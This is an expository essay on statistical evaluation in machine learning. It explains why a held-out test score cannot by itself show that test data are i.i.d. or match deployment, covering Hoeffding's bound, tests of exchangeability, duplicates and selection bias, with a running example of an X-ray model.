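# Can a machine-learning evaluation verify that its test conditions match deployment?

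## What does a held-out test score assume about deployment?

Evaluation in machine learning estimates how often a model will be right on new cases. A model is a program that a developer fits to examples instead of writing by hand, such as a spam filter fitted to old emails, or a system for reading chest X-rays fitted to images on which radiologists have marked the disease. The fitting is called training. Each example has an input (the email or X-ray) and a label (the right answer), and training adjusts the model until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. Agreement on the training examples is little evidence that the model will be right on new ones, because it can memorise them. Developers therefore keep some of the labelled data out of training, as a *held-out test set*, and score the finished model on it. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes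 this split as the one simple trick on which the whole field depends.

People usually care about how a system performs in *deployment*, its real use after the evaluation, rather than on the test set itself. A hospital that buys the X-ray reader, for example, cares about next year's patients. The test score is a sound guide to deployment only if the test cases and the deployment cases come from the same distribution, a condition called the *no-shift assumption*. The evaluator usually computes the score before deployment begins, from test cases only, and it is far from obvious that these cases contain any evidence about whether the assumption is true.

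### Distributions, i.i.d. data and shift

A *distribution* gives a probability to every possible case. For the X-ray reader, a case is a pair $(x, y)$ of image and diagnosis, and the distribution $P(x, y)$ fixes how common each sort of image is and how often each diagnosis goes with it. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, defines the *true error* of a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) as the probability that it mislabels a case from the distribution. The evaluator can't observe the true error without knowing the distribution, but can observe the *empirical error*, here the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong. In Langford's example, a weather forecaster who always predicts "no rain" might be wrong on 38 days out of 100 while having a true error of 50%.

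Data are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed) if each item is a separate draw from one fixed distribution. Cards are i.i.d. if each one is returned to the deck and the deck is reshuffled before the next draw. Ten cards dealt without replacement are not i.i.d., because drawing an ace makes the next card less likely to be an ace. They are still *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the same ten cards is equally likely. Every i.i.d. sequence is therefore exchangeable, but an exchangeable sequence need not be i.i.d.

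*Distribution shift* is any difference between the distribution of the test data and that of the deployment data. Since $P(x, y)$ equals both $P(x)P(y \mid x)$ and $P(y)P(x \mid y)$, there are several places where the difference can sit, and three of them have names:

- **Covariate shift.** $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ stays. Testers try an app for naming dog breeds on summer photographs, and its users then point it at dogs in the snow. A given photograph still shows the same breed as it would have done in July.
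- **Label shift.** $P(y)$ changes and $P(x \mid y)$ stays. In an epidemic more of a doctor's patients have flu, though flu produces the same symptoms as before.
- **Concept shift.** $P(y \mid x)$ changes. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, has the example of soft drinks, whose name depends on the part of the United States in which one asks. The same picture of a fizzy drink needs a different caption after a long enough drive.

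The categories overlap a little. During the epidemic, a cough becomes more likely to mean flu, so $P(y \mid x)$ changes under label shift too, but concept shift is the more natural name when the link between input and label has itself changed. For covariate shift, *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) also requires that every input that can occur in deployment was possible in the original data. If the summer photographs could not have included a husky half buried in a snowdrift, an unchanged $P(y \mid x)$ on other inputs does not help with that photograph.

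### The guarantee, and where i.i.d. enters it

The standard justification for trusting a held-out score is an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. Suppose that the developer has finished the model, and that the evaluator then draws $n$ test items. Let $Z_i$ be 1 if the model errs on item $i$ and 0 if it does not. The empirical error $\hat R$ is the average of the $Z_i$, and $R$ is the probability of an error on any one item. The aim is to bound the chance that $\hat R$ lands far from $R$. For any positive number $s$,

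$$\Pr(\hat R - R \ge \varepsilon) \;\le\; e^{-sn\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{s\sum_i (Z_i - R)}\right] \;=\; e^{-sn\varepsilon}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{s(Z_i - R)}\right] \;\le\; e^{-sn\varepsilon + ns^2/8}.$$

The first step is Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity can exceed $a$ times its own mean with probability at most $1/a$. The equals sign in the middle is the step that uses *independence*: only for independent items does the mean of the product split into a product of means. The last step uses a lemma of Hoeffding's about variables that have mean zero and stay within an interval of length one. *Identical distribution* enters here, because $Z_i - R$ has mean zero for every item only if every item has the same error probability $R$. Choosing $s = 4\varepsilon$ makes the right-hand side as small as possible, namely $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The same argument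 covers errors in the other direction, so

$$\Pr(|\hat R - R| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to a permitted failure rate $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2n}$, which matches the two-sided form in Langford's tutorial.

The phrase "has finished the model" implies another condition, that the test data played no part in shaping the model. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), a thesis, explains why the same argument fails on the training set. The training data shaped the model, so once the model is taken as given, those data can no longer be treated as a fresh random draw. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) list three conditions for treating the empirical error as the true error: the test data are independent of the model, they are i.i.d., and there are enough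 of them.

The number of test items needed depends on the margin. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) calculates that a margin of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence requires 185 items, while a margin of one point at 99% confidence requires 26,492. With 10,000 items and 95% confidence, the margin is $\sqrt{\ln 40 / 20{,}000}$, or about 0.0136, so a model that gets 90% of the items right has a true accuracy between roughly 88.6% and 91.4%. The 95% describes the procedure, meaning that if the evaluator drew many such test sets, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value. Hoeffding's bound is also conservative. For the forecaster with 38 errors in 100 days, Langford's 90% confidence interval for the error rate is 26% to 50% using the square-root formula and 30% to 47% using an exact calculation.

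This strong result takes little work to derive and holds for any model and any distribution, but the derivation does not involve deployment. $R$ is the error probability under whatever distribution produced the test items. Even the requirement of identical distribution affects the meaning of $R$ more than the inequality. If the items had different error probabilities, the same steps would work with $R$ replaced by the average of those probabilities. *A New Application of Hoeffding's Inequality Can Give Traders Early Warning* (2025) similarly observes that learning theorists always apply the inequality to draws from one unchanging distribution whose mean is the future error rate, though Hoeffding's original formulation does not require that link. Users of the score supply the link when they read $R$ as the error rate in deployment, which is the no-shift assumption.

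An example shows how much can hang on it. Take the model with 90% accuracy on 10,000 items, and suppose that one deployment case in ten is of a kind that the test set lacks altogether: X-rays from a portable scanner, perhaps. On these the model is right 40% of the time. Its accuracy in deployment is then

$$0.9 \times 0.90 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 0.85,$$

which is well outside the interval from 88.6% to 91.4%. The interval is correct as a statement about X-rays of the old kind. Collecting more of them makes matters worse in one respect, since a million test items would shrink the margin to about 0.14 points and the evaluator would report 90% with great confidence. The gap itself is the share of new cases times the drop in accuracy on them, $0.1 \times 0.5$, or five points. The number of test items does not occur in that product.

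### Three claims in one abbreviation

Langford's tutorial describes the independent drawing of examples from the distribution as the "only unverifiable assumption". *Quantitative probing* (Grünbaum, Stern and Lang, 2022) states the assumption more fully than most, saying that every sample used to fit the model and every sample the finished model will ever receive comes from the same distribution, independently of all the others. The paper remarks that authors seldom state this because it is so deeply ingrained in how people think about machine learning. Although Langford counts it as one assumption, it contains three claims that can be true or false separately.

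One assumption is that the test items are independent of one another. If they aren't, the margin of error is wrong. Suppose the 10,000 X-rays are ten images each from 1,000 patients, and the model tends to get all of a patient's images right or all of them wrong. If it always does, the evaluator has only 1,000 independent results, and the correct margin is 4.3 points instead of 1.4. Langford raises the same concern about his weather data, where today's rain is related to yesterday's, and judges independence a reasonable approximation for days that are far apart. There are limits to how well a sample can reveal dependence among its own items. Even if the items are independent, the other assumptions can fail, since a hundred well-separated days could all fall in summer.

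Another claim is that the training data and the test data share a distribution. LORIA's *Estimating the risk with a test sample* notes that there is typically a single data set, which the developer divides at random into a training part and a test part. Every assignment of items to the two parts is equally probable, so the parts can differ only by chance. Because the developer makes the split at random, this claim requires no assumption about the world. A match between training and test data helps the model do well on the test, but the score is valid without it, because the derivation above did not use the training distribution. A model trained on cartoons and tested on photographs gets a valid score for photographs, though probably a poor one.

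A held-out test score also assumes that test and deployment data share a distribution. This is the no-shift assumption, and a random split provides no evidence for it. The split only divides data already collected, so if a hospital archive ends in 2023, the test set can't include patients from 2026. A random split can even inflate the score. If the archive has ten images per patient and the images are split at random, most patients will have images in both the training and test sets. The test then mostly measures performance on patients whose images were used in training, whereas deployment involves new patients.

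Nickel (2024), in *No Free Delivery Service*, distinguishes the *sampling distribution*, which produced the data, from the *target distribution*, which somebody wants to know about. In one of his examples, a film recommender is supposed to infer what a user would think of any film in the catalogue, so the target distribution weights every pairing of user and film equally. The recorded ratings cover a much narrower range, because people mostly rate films that they chose or that an earlier recommender showed them, and popular films dominate. A random split gives both halves the same skew, so a model can score well on the held-out half without anyone having checked its predictions for the obscure films that make up most of the catalogue. If the collector controls the sampling and draws from the target distribution, the two distributions are the same and the Hoeffding guarantee applies in full.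 Nickel argues that modern applications have grown too large for this, so developers use whatever data a social system happens to produce.

The same gap appears in measurement theory. The three conditions given by Freiesleben and Zezulka justify a claim only about the population from which the test data were drawn. Freiesleben and Zezulka write any broader inference as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$, where the measured performance $M(F)$ of a set of models, together with additional assumptions $A$, implies the intended conclusion $I$. The conclusion "It will be right 90% of the time in our hospital" depends on including the no-shift assumption in $A$, and a test score of 90% cannot supply that assumption.

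Official guidance on testing language models has begun to make part of this explicit. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards institute NIST, separates *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance across all similar questions. The confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for chance in which questions were included in the test. Making this distinction is better than reporting one number without explaining what it means. However, generalized accuracy only covers questions similar to those in the benchmark, which may differ from the questions users will ask.

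### What the evaluator has to hand

Whether anyone can check the no-shift assumption depends on the data available. A check is *inside the evaluation* if it uses only what the evaluator has when computing the score: the test items, their labels, the model's outputs and the record of how the items were collected. The evidence comes in three grades, each adding to the one before.

Labelled test data alone cannot show whether deployment will match the test. In the X-ray example, the 10,000 test items and the model's outputs on them would be the same if portable scanners did not exist. The record of how the data was collected may help, for instance if it shows that every image came from one fixed machine, but somebody must also know which machines the hospital will use. Nickel points out that a validation method cannot be used to validate the assumptions its own validity depends on without circularity.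 He traces the underlying problem of inferring unseen cases from seen ones back to David Hume.

Garg and colleagues regard it as common for a practitioner to have labelled data from before deployment and a stream of new, unlabelled inputs. The evaluator can then compare the two sets of inputs. Among 10,000 new X-rays, about 1,000 would come from the portable scanner, and the evaluator can notice them if they look different enough. The model's accuracy on those images remains unknown. If the model is still 90% accurate on the familiar kind, its accuracy in deployment could be anything from 81%, if it fails on every portable image, to 91%, if it gets them all right. The inputs alone can't confirm even that 90%, because concept shift can change the right answers without changing how the images look.

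An evaluator who also has labelled deployment outcomes can score the model again on deployment cases. If the model scored 85% on 2,500 of them, drawn at random, Hoeffding's margin would be 2.7 points, and the resulting interval of 82.3% to 87.7% would not overlap the one from the original test. Garg and colleagues call this the straightforward approach but say people avoid it because fresh labels are prohibitively expensive and slow to collect, especially if the deployment distribution keeps changing. In the X-ray case, the outcomes also exist only because the hospital has already been using the system on patients. The new score describes the months from which the 2,500 cases came, so anyone who applies it to the following year is again assuming no shift.

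## Can a sample show that its items are independent and identically distributed?

The margin of error around a held-out score depends on the test items being i.i.d. This is a more modest assumption than the no-shift assumption, because it concerns only items the evaluator already has, and it seems like something a statistical test could check. Such a test is a rule that raises an alarm on some data sets and not on others. Its *level* is the upper limit it sets on the probability of an alarm when the data are i.i.d., whatever their distribution. Its *power* against a particular departure from i.i.d. is the probability of an alarm when the data depart in that way. A rule that ignores the data and raises an alarm at random one time in twenty has a level of 5% and a power of 5% against every departure, so a test is worth running only where its power exceeds its level.

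No test can rule out every way in which a sample's items might fail to be independent and identically distributed. Freedman (2009), in *Diagnostics Cannot Have Much Power Against General Alternatives*, shows this separately for each property. No test can check independence against general forms of dependence. Even if the items are assumed to be independent, tests generally lack the power to detect differences in their distributions.

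### Why no test detects every departure

A simplified argument shows that a test of independence with level $\alpha$ has power at most $\alpha$ against any kind of dependence. For any data set $x_1, \dots, x_n$, there is a process that produces exactly those items in that order with certainty. The items are independent, since learning one gives no new information about the others. The test can therefore reject independence on this data set with probability at most $\alpha$. Because the data set was arbitrary, the same limit applies to every data set, including those produced by dependent processes. *Testing Independence of Exchangeable Random Variables* (Hutter, 2022) gives this argument in passing, on the way to a more positive result.

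The argument for i.i.d. tests takes one more step, because the process with fixed values is not i.i.d. and a test may raise an alarm on it. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the probability that the test raises an alarm on data set $x$. If the data are i.i.d. from some continuous distribution, the average of $\varphi(x)$ is at most $\alpha$, so some data set $x$ has $\varphi(x) \le \alpha$. A continuous distribution practically never produces the same value twice, so we can choose such an $x$ whose items all differ. The process that fixes each item $i$ at the value $x_i$ is independent, but no two of its items have the same distribution. It produces $x$ every time, so the test raises an alarm with probability $\varphi(x) \le \alpha$.

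With a small change, the argument also covers processes without fixed values, which are more realistic. Freedman starts with the hypotheses that distributions are continuous and have densities, which are themselves untestable without additional structure, and then assumes smooth distributions before turning to independence. Smoothness rules out fixed values, so let item $i$ instead be uniformly distributed over a tiny band around $x_i$. For almost every $x$, the average of $\varphi$ over a narrow enough band is as close as one likes to $\varphi(x)$, so the test does no better than before.

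Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) give a simpler example in *Testing exchangeability*. Somebody uses one coin for the first flip and a different coin for all the later ones. Suppose the first coin lands heads 90% of the time and the second 50%. The sequence is not even exchangeable, because heads is more likely on the first flip than on any other. Still, any sequence of results is at most $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ times as likely as it would be if every flip used the fair coin. A test at the 5% level therefore rejects exchangeability with probability at most 9%, however many flips follow, because only the first flip provides evidence about the odd coin.

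These results rule out a single test with power against every departure from the i.i.d. assumption, but not a test for one particular departure. Freedman writes that diagnostics have little power "unless alternative hypotheses can be narrowly defined".

### Looking for a pattern in the order

Suppose that a model gets 20 of 100 test items wrong and the evaluator suspects that the errors are clustered. The evaluator can count the *runs*, meaning unbroken stretches of right answers or of wrong ones. If the items are i.i.d., the 20 errors are equally likely to occupy any 20 of the 100 places, so the expected number of runs is $1 + 2 \cdot 20 \cdot 80/100 = 33$, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. A record with only 15 runs is more than five standard deviations too low, which would almost never happen by chance.

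The runs test needs a complete record. Ramdas and colleagues want to test for exchangeability while the flips are still coming in, and to stop as soon as there is enough evidence. Rejecting exchangeability also rejects i.i.d., since every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable. The usual tool for this is a *test supermartingale*, which can be pictured as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, then after any history, the expected wealth after the next flip is no higher than the present wealth. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so rejecting the hypothesis when it does gives a test at the 5% level, however long the gambler plays.

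A test supermartingale has no power to detect departures from exchangeability. It tracks the wealth of a gambler whose bets must be fair or unfavourable for every possible coin at once, including one that lands heads almost every time. If the gambler's wealth rose after heads, the expected wealth would rise with that coin, which the rule forbids. The same argument with a coin that almost always lands tails shows that the wealth can't rise after tails. The gambler therefore never makes money on any sequence, even a thousand flips that alternate perfectly. Ramdas and colleagues reach the same result by a more general argument. A test supermartingale for several processes remains one if someone switches between those processes midway, depending on the results so far, and switching coins before every flip can imitate any sequence of heads and tails.

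An *e-process* avoids this problem by relaxing the rule that every bet must be fair or unfavourable after every history. It is a non-negative running score whose expected value, if the hypothesis is true, is at most 1 as judged from the start, whenever one chooses to stop. That choice may depend on the results so far but not on future ones. By Markov's inequality, raising an alarm when the score reaches 20 still keeps the probability of a false alarm to at most 5%.

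One way to build an e-process is to divide the probability of the data under the suspected pattern by their probability under the best-fitting single coin. The best-fitting coin makes the data at least as probable as the true coin does, so the score never exceeds the ratio with the true coin in the denominator, and that ratio is a fair bet. For example, if the suspected pattern is strict alternation starting with tails, and the flips follow it, the numerator is 1. After four flips the best-fitting coin is a fair one, which gives the data a probability of 1/16, so the score is 16. After the fifth flip the score is about 29, and the test raises its alarm.

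Ramdas and colleagues mainly consider *Markov chains*, where the chance of heads depends on the last result or the last few. These cover much more than perfect alternation. Their score averages over all chains that depend only on the last result. If the chance of heads after heads differs from the chance after tails, the score grows exponentially and the test's power tends to 1, provided the chain can't get stuck. The proviso is needed because a chain stuck on heads looks exactly like a coin that always lands heads.

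This test misses an obvious pattern, the sequence that repeats two tails and two heads forever. In that sequence, the next flip is heads half of the time after either tails or heads, so counting which result follows which doesn't reveal the pattern, and the score falls towards zero. A version that looks two flips back detects it easily. Ramdas and colleagues also show how to combine the versions that look back one flip, two flips and so on without end, by giving each a share of the initial stake. The combined test has power against infinitely many patterns, but these still don't include the odd first coin.

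Vladimir Vovk has a different method, which Ramdas and colleagues name as the work closest to their own. His *conformal test martingales* rank each new item by how strange it looks compared with the items so far, breaking ties at random. If the items are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely and the earlier ranks don't help predict the next one. A gambler can therefore bet that, say, recent items will keep ranking among the strangest, and he makes a lot of money if they do. The impossibility result does not apply, because it concerns gamblers who bet on the full record of the data, and this one bets only on the ranks. If a hospital installs a new scanner in June, the first June images rank near the top and the gambler profits. By December the archive may hold so many of the new images that they no longer look strange, so he has to make his money before then. The method also suits a system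 already in use, where cases arrive one at a time.

### How general is a general test?

Li, Mueller and Yao (2025), in *A General Test for Independent and Identically Distributed Hypothesis*, propose a test for which nobody has to specify a pattern in advance, and which works on images and networks as well as numbers. The idea is that in i.i.d. data, items that are close together in the file should be no more alike than items that are far apart. Let $h$ be some measure of the similarity of two items. For each $t$ between 0 and 1, they compute

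$$U_n(t) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{0 < |i-j| \le nt} h(X_i, X_j),$$

which adds up the similarities of all pairs no more than $nt$ places apart. They then compare $U_n(t)$ with the share of the overall total that such pairs ought to contribute if position made no difference. The test statistic is the largest gap over all $t$, times $\sqrt{n}$. To find out how large the gap gets by chance, they recompute it many times with random weights on the items.

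Freedman's theorem rules out a test with power against every alternative at once, but Li and colleagues prove that their test has power in two cases. In the first, every independent item appears $m$ times in a row, and the power gets arbitrarily close to 1 for large samples if $m is large enough. In the second, the distribution changes at some point in the file, and the change must alter the average similarities by at least some constant divided by $\sqrt{n}$, so the test can detect smaller changes in larger samples. In simulations with 400 and 800 items, the test had false-alarm rates of 5.6% and 5.0% against a nominal 5%. It detected gradual drift, a change in variance and two sorts of dependence on earlier items. Tests designed for one of these problems sometimes did better on it but failed on others.

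Li and colleagues also tested the first 800 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The general test rejected i.i.d. with a p-value of 0.000 to three places (the p-value is the lowest significance level at which a test would still reject). Two change-point tests gave 0.084 and 0.081, which are not rejections at the usual 5% level. Li and colleagues then replaced each image with a short numerical summary, its first left singular vector, and the general test gave 0.569. They describe the summaries as "justified as IID by all tests". I.i.d. images would have i.i.d. summaries, but images that are not i.i.d. can have them too, and these summaries came from images that had failed the general test. An evaluator who had kept only the summaries would have seen a clean result and could not have known that the images had failed.

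The user doesn't have to choose which kind of departure to test for, but the test's construction limits which ones it can detect. It can detect a departure only if that departure affects how the similarity between items, under the chosen measure, varies with their distance in the file. Econometricians have found a comparable limit in tests of whether a regression gets the average outcome right. According to *On the lack of power of omnibus specification tests* (2009), tests designed to have power against all alternatives have substantial power against small departures only in a limited set of directions, which the user usually doesn't know.

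### What shuffling removes

All of these tests depend on the order of the data, which developers routinely destroy by shuffling the data before splitting them into training and test sets. A uniformly random shuffle makes any dataset exchangeable, so the new order contains no information about how the data arose. In the example with 20 errors in 100 items, the original file had 15 runs where 33 were expected. After a shuffle, it would have about 33. Similarly, if a hospital replaced its scanner halfway through the archive, shuffling removes the change-point by mixing old and new images evenly throughout the file.

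A popular check for drift was one of the rival methods in simulations by Li and colleagues, and it failed in every scenario, apparently as an unintended result of how they split the data. The check compares a reference sample with a later one, but they formed the two samples from the odd and even positions in the file. Any slow drift was therefore present in both samples to almost exactly the same degree. A random split has much the same effect.

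Shuffling is useful because it makes the training and test sets share a distribution. But it also removes the drift within the archive, which was probably the best hint available inside the evaluation that next year's patients would differ too. It doesn't make those patients any more like the ones in the archive. A developer could easily keep the dates, run the tests on the original order, and shuffle afterwards.

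Shuffling also does not make the data i.i.d. Hutter notes that it makes the items identically distributed, since any item is equally likely to end up in any place, but leaves them dependent if they were dependent before. Some of this dependence can still be detected, because a shuffle doesn't change how often each item occurs. For example, 26 cards drawn without replacement from a single deck contain no repeats. If the cards were i.i.d. draws from the 52 faces, the chance of this would be less than 0.2%, so halfway through the deck one can be fairly sure that the cards are not being replaced.

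The pattern of duplicates in a sample can show that its items are not i.i.d. If some items in i.i.d. data appear twice, a few others should appear once, three times or four times. Hutter shows that, whatever the distribution, the expected number of different items that appear exactly twice in a sample of size $n$ is at most about $0.184n$. If somebody copies every item in a data set once, the number is $0.5n$. The p-value then shrinks roughly like $e^{-0.271n}$, so even a hundred items are enough to reject the i.i.d. assumption.

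Copies inflate a held-out score, just as images of one patient on both sides of the split do. Developers now collect much of their data from the web, where copies are very common. In Hutter's example, a data set contains three copies of each item, and a developer sets aside 10% at random for testing. About 99% of the test items then have a copy in the training set, because a test item avoids this only if its other two copies also land in the test set. A program that only memorised its training data would get a nearly perfect score.

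Hutter's tests use only the pattern of repetitions among the items, ignoring their order and content. If all the items differ and the number of possible items is unlimited, no such test can reject i.i.d., however strong the dependence. For example, ten X-rays of the same patient are ten different files, so the tests see no repetition. If the files include patient numbers, the evaluator can count the images per patient, and finding exactly ten for every patient would be strong evidence against i.i.d. sampling. Without patient numbers, someone has to decide how similar two images must be to count as copies, a problem Hutter regards as ill-defined in theory and enormous in practice.

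It also matters that the evaluator chooses the test before looking at the data. Suppose a shuffled test set of 1,000 X-rays contains exactly 500 with the disease. An i.i.d. process produces an exact tie at most about 2.5% of the time, so a test for ties rightly suggests that somebody balanced the set on purpose. Now suppose a million coin flips give 314,159 heads, which matches the first six digits of $\pi$. No coin, however biased, has more than a 0.086% chance of producing that number. But every nearby count is about as improbable, and somebody who picks the pattern after seeing the count will always find one.

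### The coin that nobody can detect

Some exchangeable data differ from i.i.d. data in a way that even an infinite sample cannot reveal. Ramdas and colleagues describe two coins, one with a 0.3 chance of heads and one with a 0.7 chance. Somebody picks one of them at random, once, and flips it for ever. These flips are not independent. The chance of heads on the first flip is 0.5, but after a head it is more likely that the 0.7 coin is in use, and the chance of heads on the second flip becomes

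$$\frac{\tfrac12 (0.3^2 + 0.7^2)}{0.5} = 0.58.$$

Yet anyone who watches the flips sees i.i.d. flips of either a 0.3 coin or a 0.7 coin. A test with a level of 5% rejects the i.i.d. hypothesis with probability at most 5% in either case, and so at most 5% overall. The same is true for any mixture of i.i.d. processes.

Test sets can easily have this structure. Suppose one technician took all the X-rays, and the model's error rate is either 30% or 70% depending on the technician's habits. Ten thousand test images will give a narrow interval around one of these rates, and that interval will be right for this technician's images. The next hospital employs a different technician, so the error rate there could be either one. To learn that the error rate depends on the technician, the evaluator needs images by several technicians and a record of who took each one.

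Hutter's tests have to be valid for every i.i.d. process, so they can't have power against mixtures either. They succeed on shuffled cards because the cards are not a mixture. Bruno de Finetti proved that every *infinite* exchangeable sequence of heads and tails is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences, but a finite exchangeable sample need not be. In a mixture, drawing an ace never lowers the chance that the next card is an ace, because the ace is evidence for a source rich in aces. In a real deck, it lowers the chance from 4/52 to 3/51, and the sequence can't continue past the 52nd card. Similarly, in the data set with every item copied once, an item never appears again after its second copy. Hutter's tests therefore detect signs of a limited stock or of systematic copying, but miss a circumstance that all the items share.

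### Testing one departure at a time

Scientists do test the assumptions of their models. Mayo and Spanos (2004), a philosopher of science and an econometrician, defend this practice, which they call misspecification testing. On their view, an investigator can check for specific departures from the assumptions one at a time, such as a trend or dependence on the previous item, and can end up with good grounds for relying on the model. Passing a test is some evidence that a departure is absent if the test would very probably have detected it.

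This is compatible with Freedman's theorem, which rules out only tests against undefined alternatives. Suppose the X-ray model has 90% accuracy on 10,000 images and the hospital has kept the dates. The evaluator compares the accuracy on the earlier 5,000 images with that on the later 5,000. The difference has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so a test at the 5% level would detect a drop of three points more than 99% of the time. If the test detects no drop, the evaluator has strong evidence that accuracy did not fall by three points between the two halves. The same result is very weak evidence against a drop of half a point, which the test would detect only about 13% of the time. The test therefore limits how large one particular departure could be, which is often enough for the evaluator's purposes.

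Testing for more departures raises the chance of a false alarm. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have about a 64% chance of producing at least one, and a stricter level reduces power. An alarm also doesn't identify the departure. Too few runs might mean that errors cluster, or that accuracy declined steadily through the file. Analysts can ease both problems by testing several assumptions jointly, but they still need to know something about how the data arose to decide which departures to test for. People suspect that X-rays cluster by patient, for example, because they know how hospitals take them. Freedman's *Statistical Models and Causal Inference* (2009) includes its editors' account of his "conservation of rabbits" principle, which says that nobody pulls a rabbit out of a hat without putting one in first. Misspecification testing seems sound by this principle, because the investigator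 openly puts in knowledge of how the data arose and gets out a check on the departures that knowledge suggests.

If an evaluator checks patient numbers, dates and scanner records and finds no sign of clusters or drift, that may well be enough to justify using Hoeffding's margin of error on a held-out score for the population that the test items came from.

The no-shift assumption can't be tested from the sample even against an alternative narrow enough to satisfy Freedman. Suppose the model's error rate will double on the day of release. All 10,000 test items date from before the release and are i.i.d., as the hypothesis requires, so any test on them raises an alarm only at its false-alarm rate. Five years without drift give some reason to expect a sixth if hospitals tend to change gradually, but the evaluator has to know already that they do.

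## If a test set cannot prove that it is representative, can it be made so?

Suppose an evaluator knew that the 10,000 X-rays in a test set were i.i.d. draws from a distribution $P$. The deployment cases will come from some distribution $Q$. Because the test set contains no deployment cases, the probability of drawing these particular X-rays depends only on $P$, whatever $Q$ is. If the evaluator thought before the test that there was a 25% chance of a serious shift between $P$ and $Q$, the test items give no reason to change that estimate, unless the evaluator can compare them with something already known about deployment.

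Pollsters have a similar problem. The answers of 1,000 people do not show whether those people resemble the rest of the country, so pollsters who want a representative sample rely on how they choose people, ideally at random from a list of everybody. An evaluator can choose test items the same way, which makes the test set representative of whatever is on the list, but most deployment cases are not on any list yet.

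### How selection distorts a score

Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, object to the usual assumption of an abstract distribution behind the data, partly because it leaves out how the sample was collected. They prefer to start from a finite population, and adapt some learning theory to it. Here the population is a long list of actual uses of the model, numbered from 1 to $N$, and the test set contains $n$ of them. An identity from Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives the exact difference between the error rate in the test set and on the whole list.

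Let $Z_j$ be 1 if the model errs on use $j$ and 0 if it does not, and let $I_j$ be 1 if use $j$ is in the test set and 0 if it is not. Now imagine picking one use from the list, with every use equally likely. The error rate on the whole list, $R_N$, is the expected value of $Z$ for that use. The test error $\hat R$ counts only the uses with $I = 1$, so it equals $\mathbb{E}[IZ]/\mathbb{E}[I]$. The difference is

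$$\hat R - R_N = \frac{\mathbb{E}[IZ] - \mathbb{E}[I]\,\mathbb{E}[Z]}{\mathbb{E}[I]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(I, Z)}{n/N}.$$

A covariance is a correlation times the two standard deviations. Call the correlation $\rho$ and the standard deviation of the errors $\sigma$. The standard deviation of $I$ is $\sqrt{(n/N)(1 - n/N)}$, and dividing it by $n/N$ leaves $\sqrt{(N-n)/n}$. Therefore

$$\hat R - R_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma.$$

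This is plain algebra, and it holds however the uses arose and however anybody picked the test set.

Suppose people use a model 10 million times, it errs on 10% of those uses, and the test set contains 10,000 of the uses. Then $\sigma$ is 0.3 and the middle factor is about 31.6. If $\rho$ is $-0.005$, the test error is too low by $0.005 \times 31.6 \times 0.3$, or about 4.7 points, so the evaluator reports an error rate of 5.3% instead of 10%. The usual standard error is $0.3/\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 0.3 points, so the reported rate is off by nearly 16 standard errors. A random sample of 40 uses would typically estimate the error rate about as accurately as this test set.

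In the example, a correlation of 0.005 means that a use on which the model errs is half as likely to enter the test set as one on which it succeeds. The correlation is so small because only one use in a thousand is in the test set, which keeps any correlation with inclusion close to zero. A bias this strong is easy to produce. Someone assembling an X-ray archive may throw out the blurred images, which are probably the ones the model gets wrong.

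If items the model gets wrong are still half as likely to be included, a test set of a million items will also show an error rate of 5.3%, with a standard error of 0.03 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The figure of 0.005 is his estimate, from the 2016 US presidential election, of the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it in a large online survey. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

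Meng also argues that the error, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of the population size. This holds when the correlation stays the same. But if the test set stays at 10,000 items and items the model gets wrong stay half as likely to be included as items it gets right, the correlation shrinks as the population grows. The error is then almost the same for a population of 10 million as for one of 10 billion. The relative chance of inclusion is therefore probably more useful to an evaluator than the correlation.

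Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, produced this kind of bias on purpose. They used PRISM, a data set of conversations with language models in which users rated every response. They made responses that the user had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as the others, then estimated average satisfaction as if they had sampled at random. When they sampled 5% of the data, the correlation had a magnitude of 0.029. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time. Prediction-powered inference, a popular method for improving estimates when labels are few, does not solve the problem. It uses a prediction for every item and corrects the average using the labelled items, so a biased choice of labelled items biases the correction too.

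### Why the test set does not reveal the correlation

An evaluator who knew $\rho$ could use the identity to correct the score. But $I = 1$ for every item in the test set, and a correlation cannot be computed for a quantity that never varies. To compute $\rho$, the evaluator would need to know how often the model errs on uses outside the test set, which is what the test was supposed to estimate.

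In the example, the test set contains about 526 errors and 9,474 right answers. Without any assumption about how these items were selected, we can conclude only that the model makes at least 526 errors in 10 million uses and gets at least 9,474 right. Its error rate could be anything from 0.005% to 99.9%.

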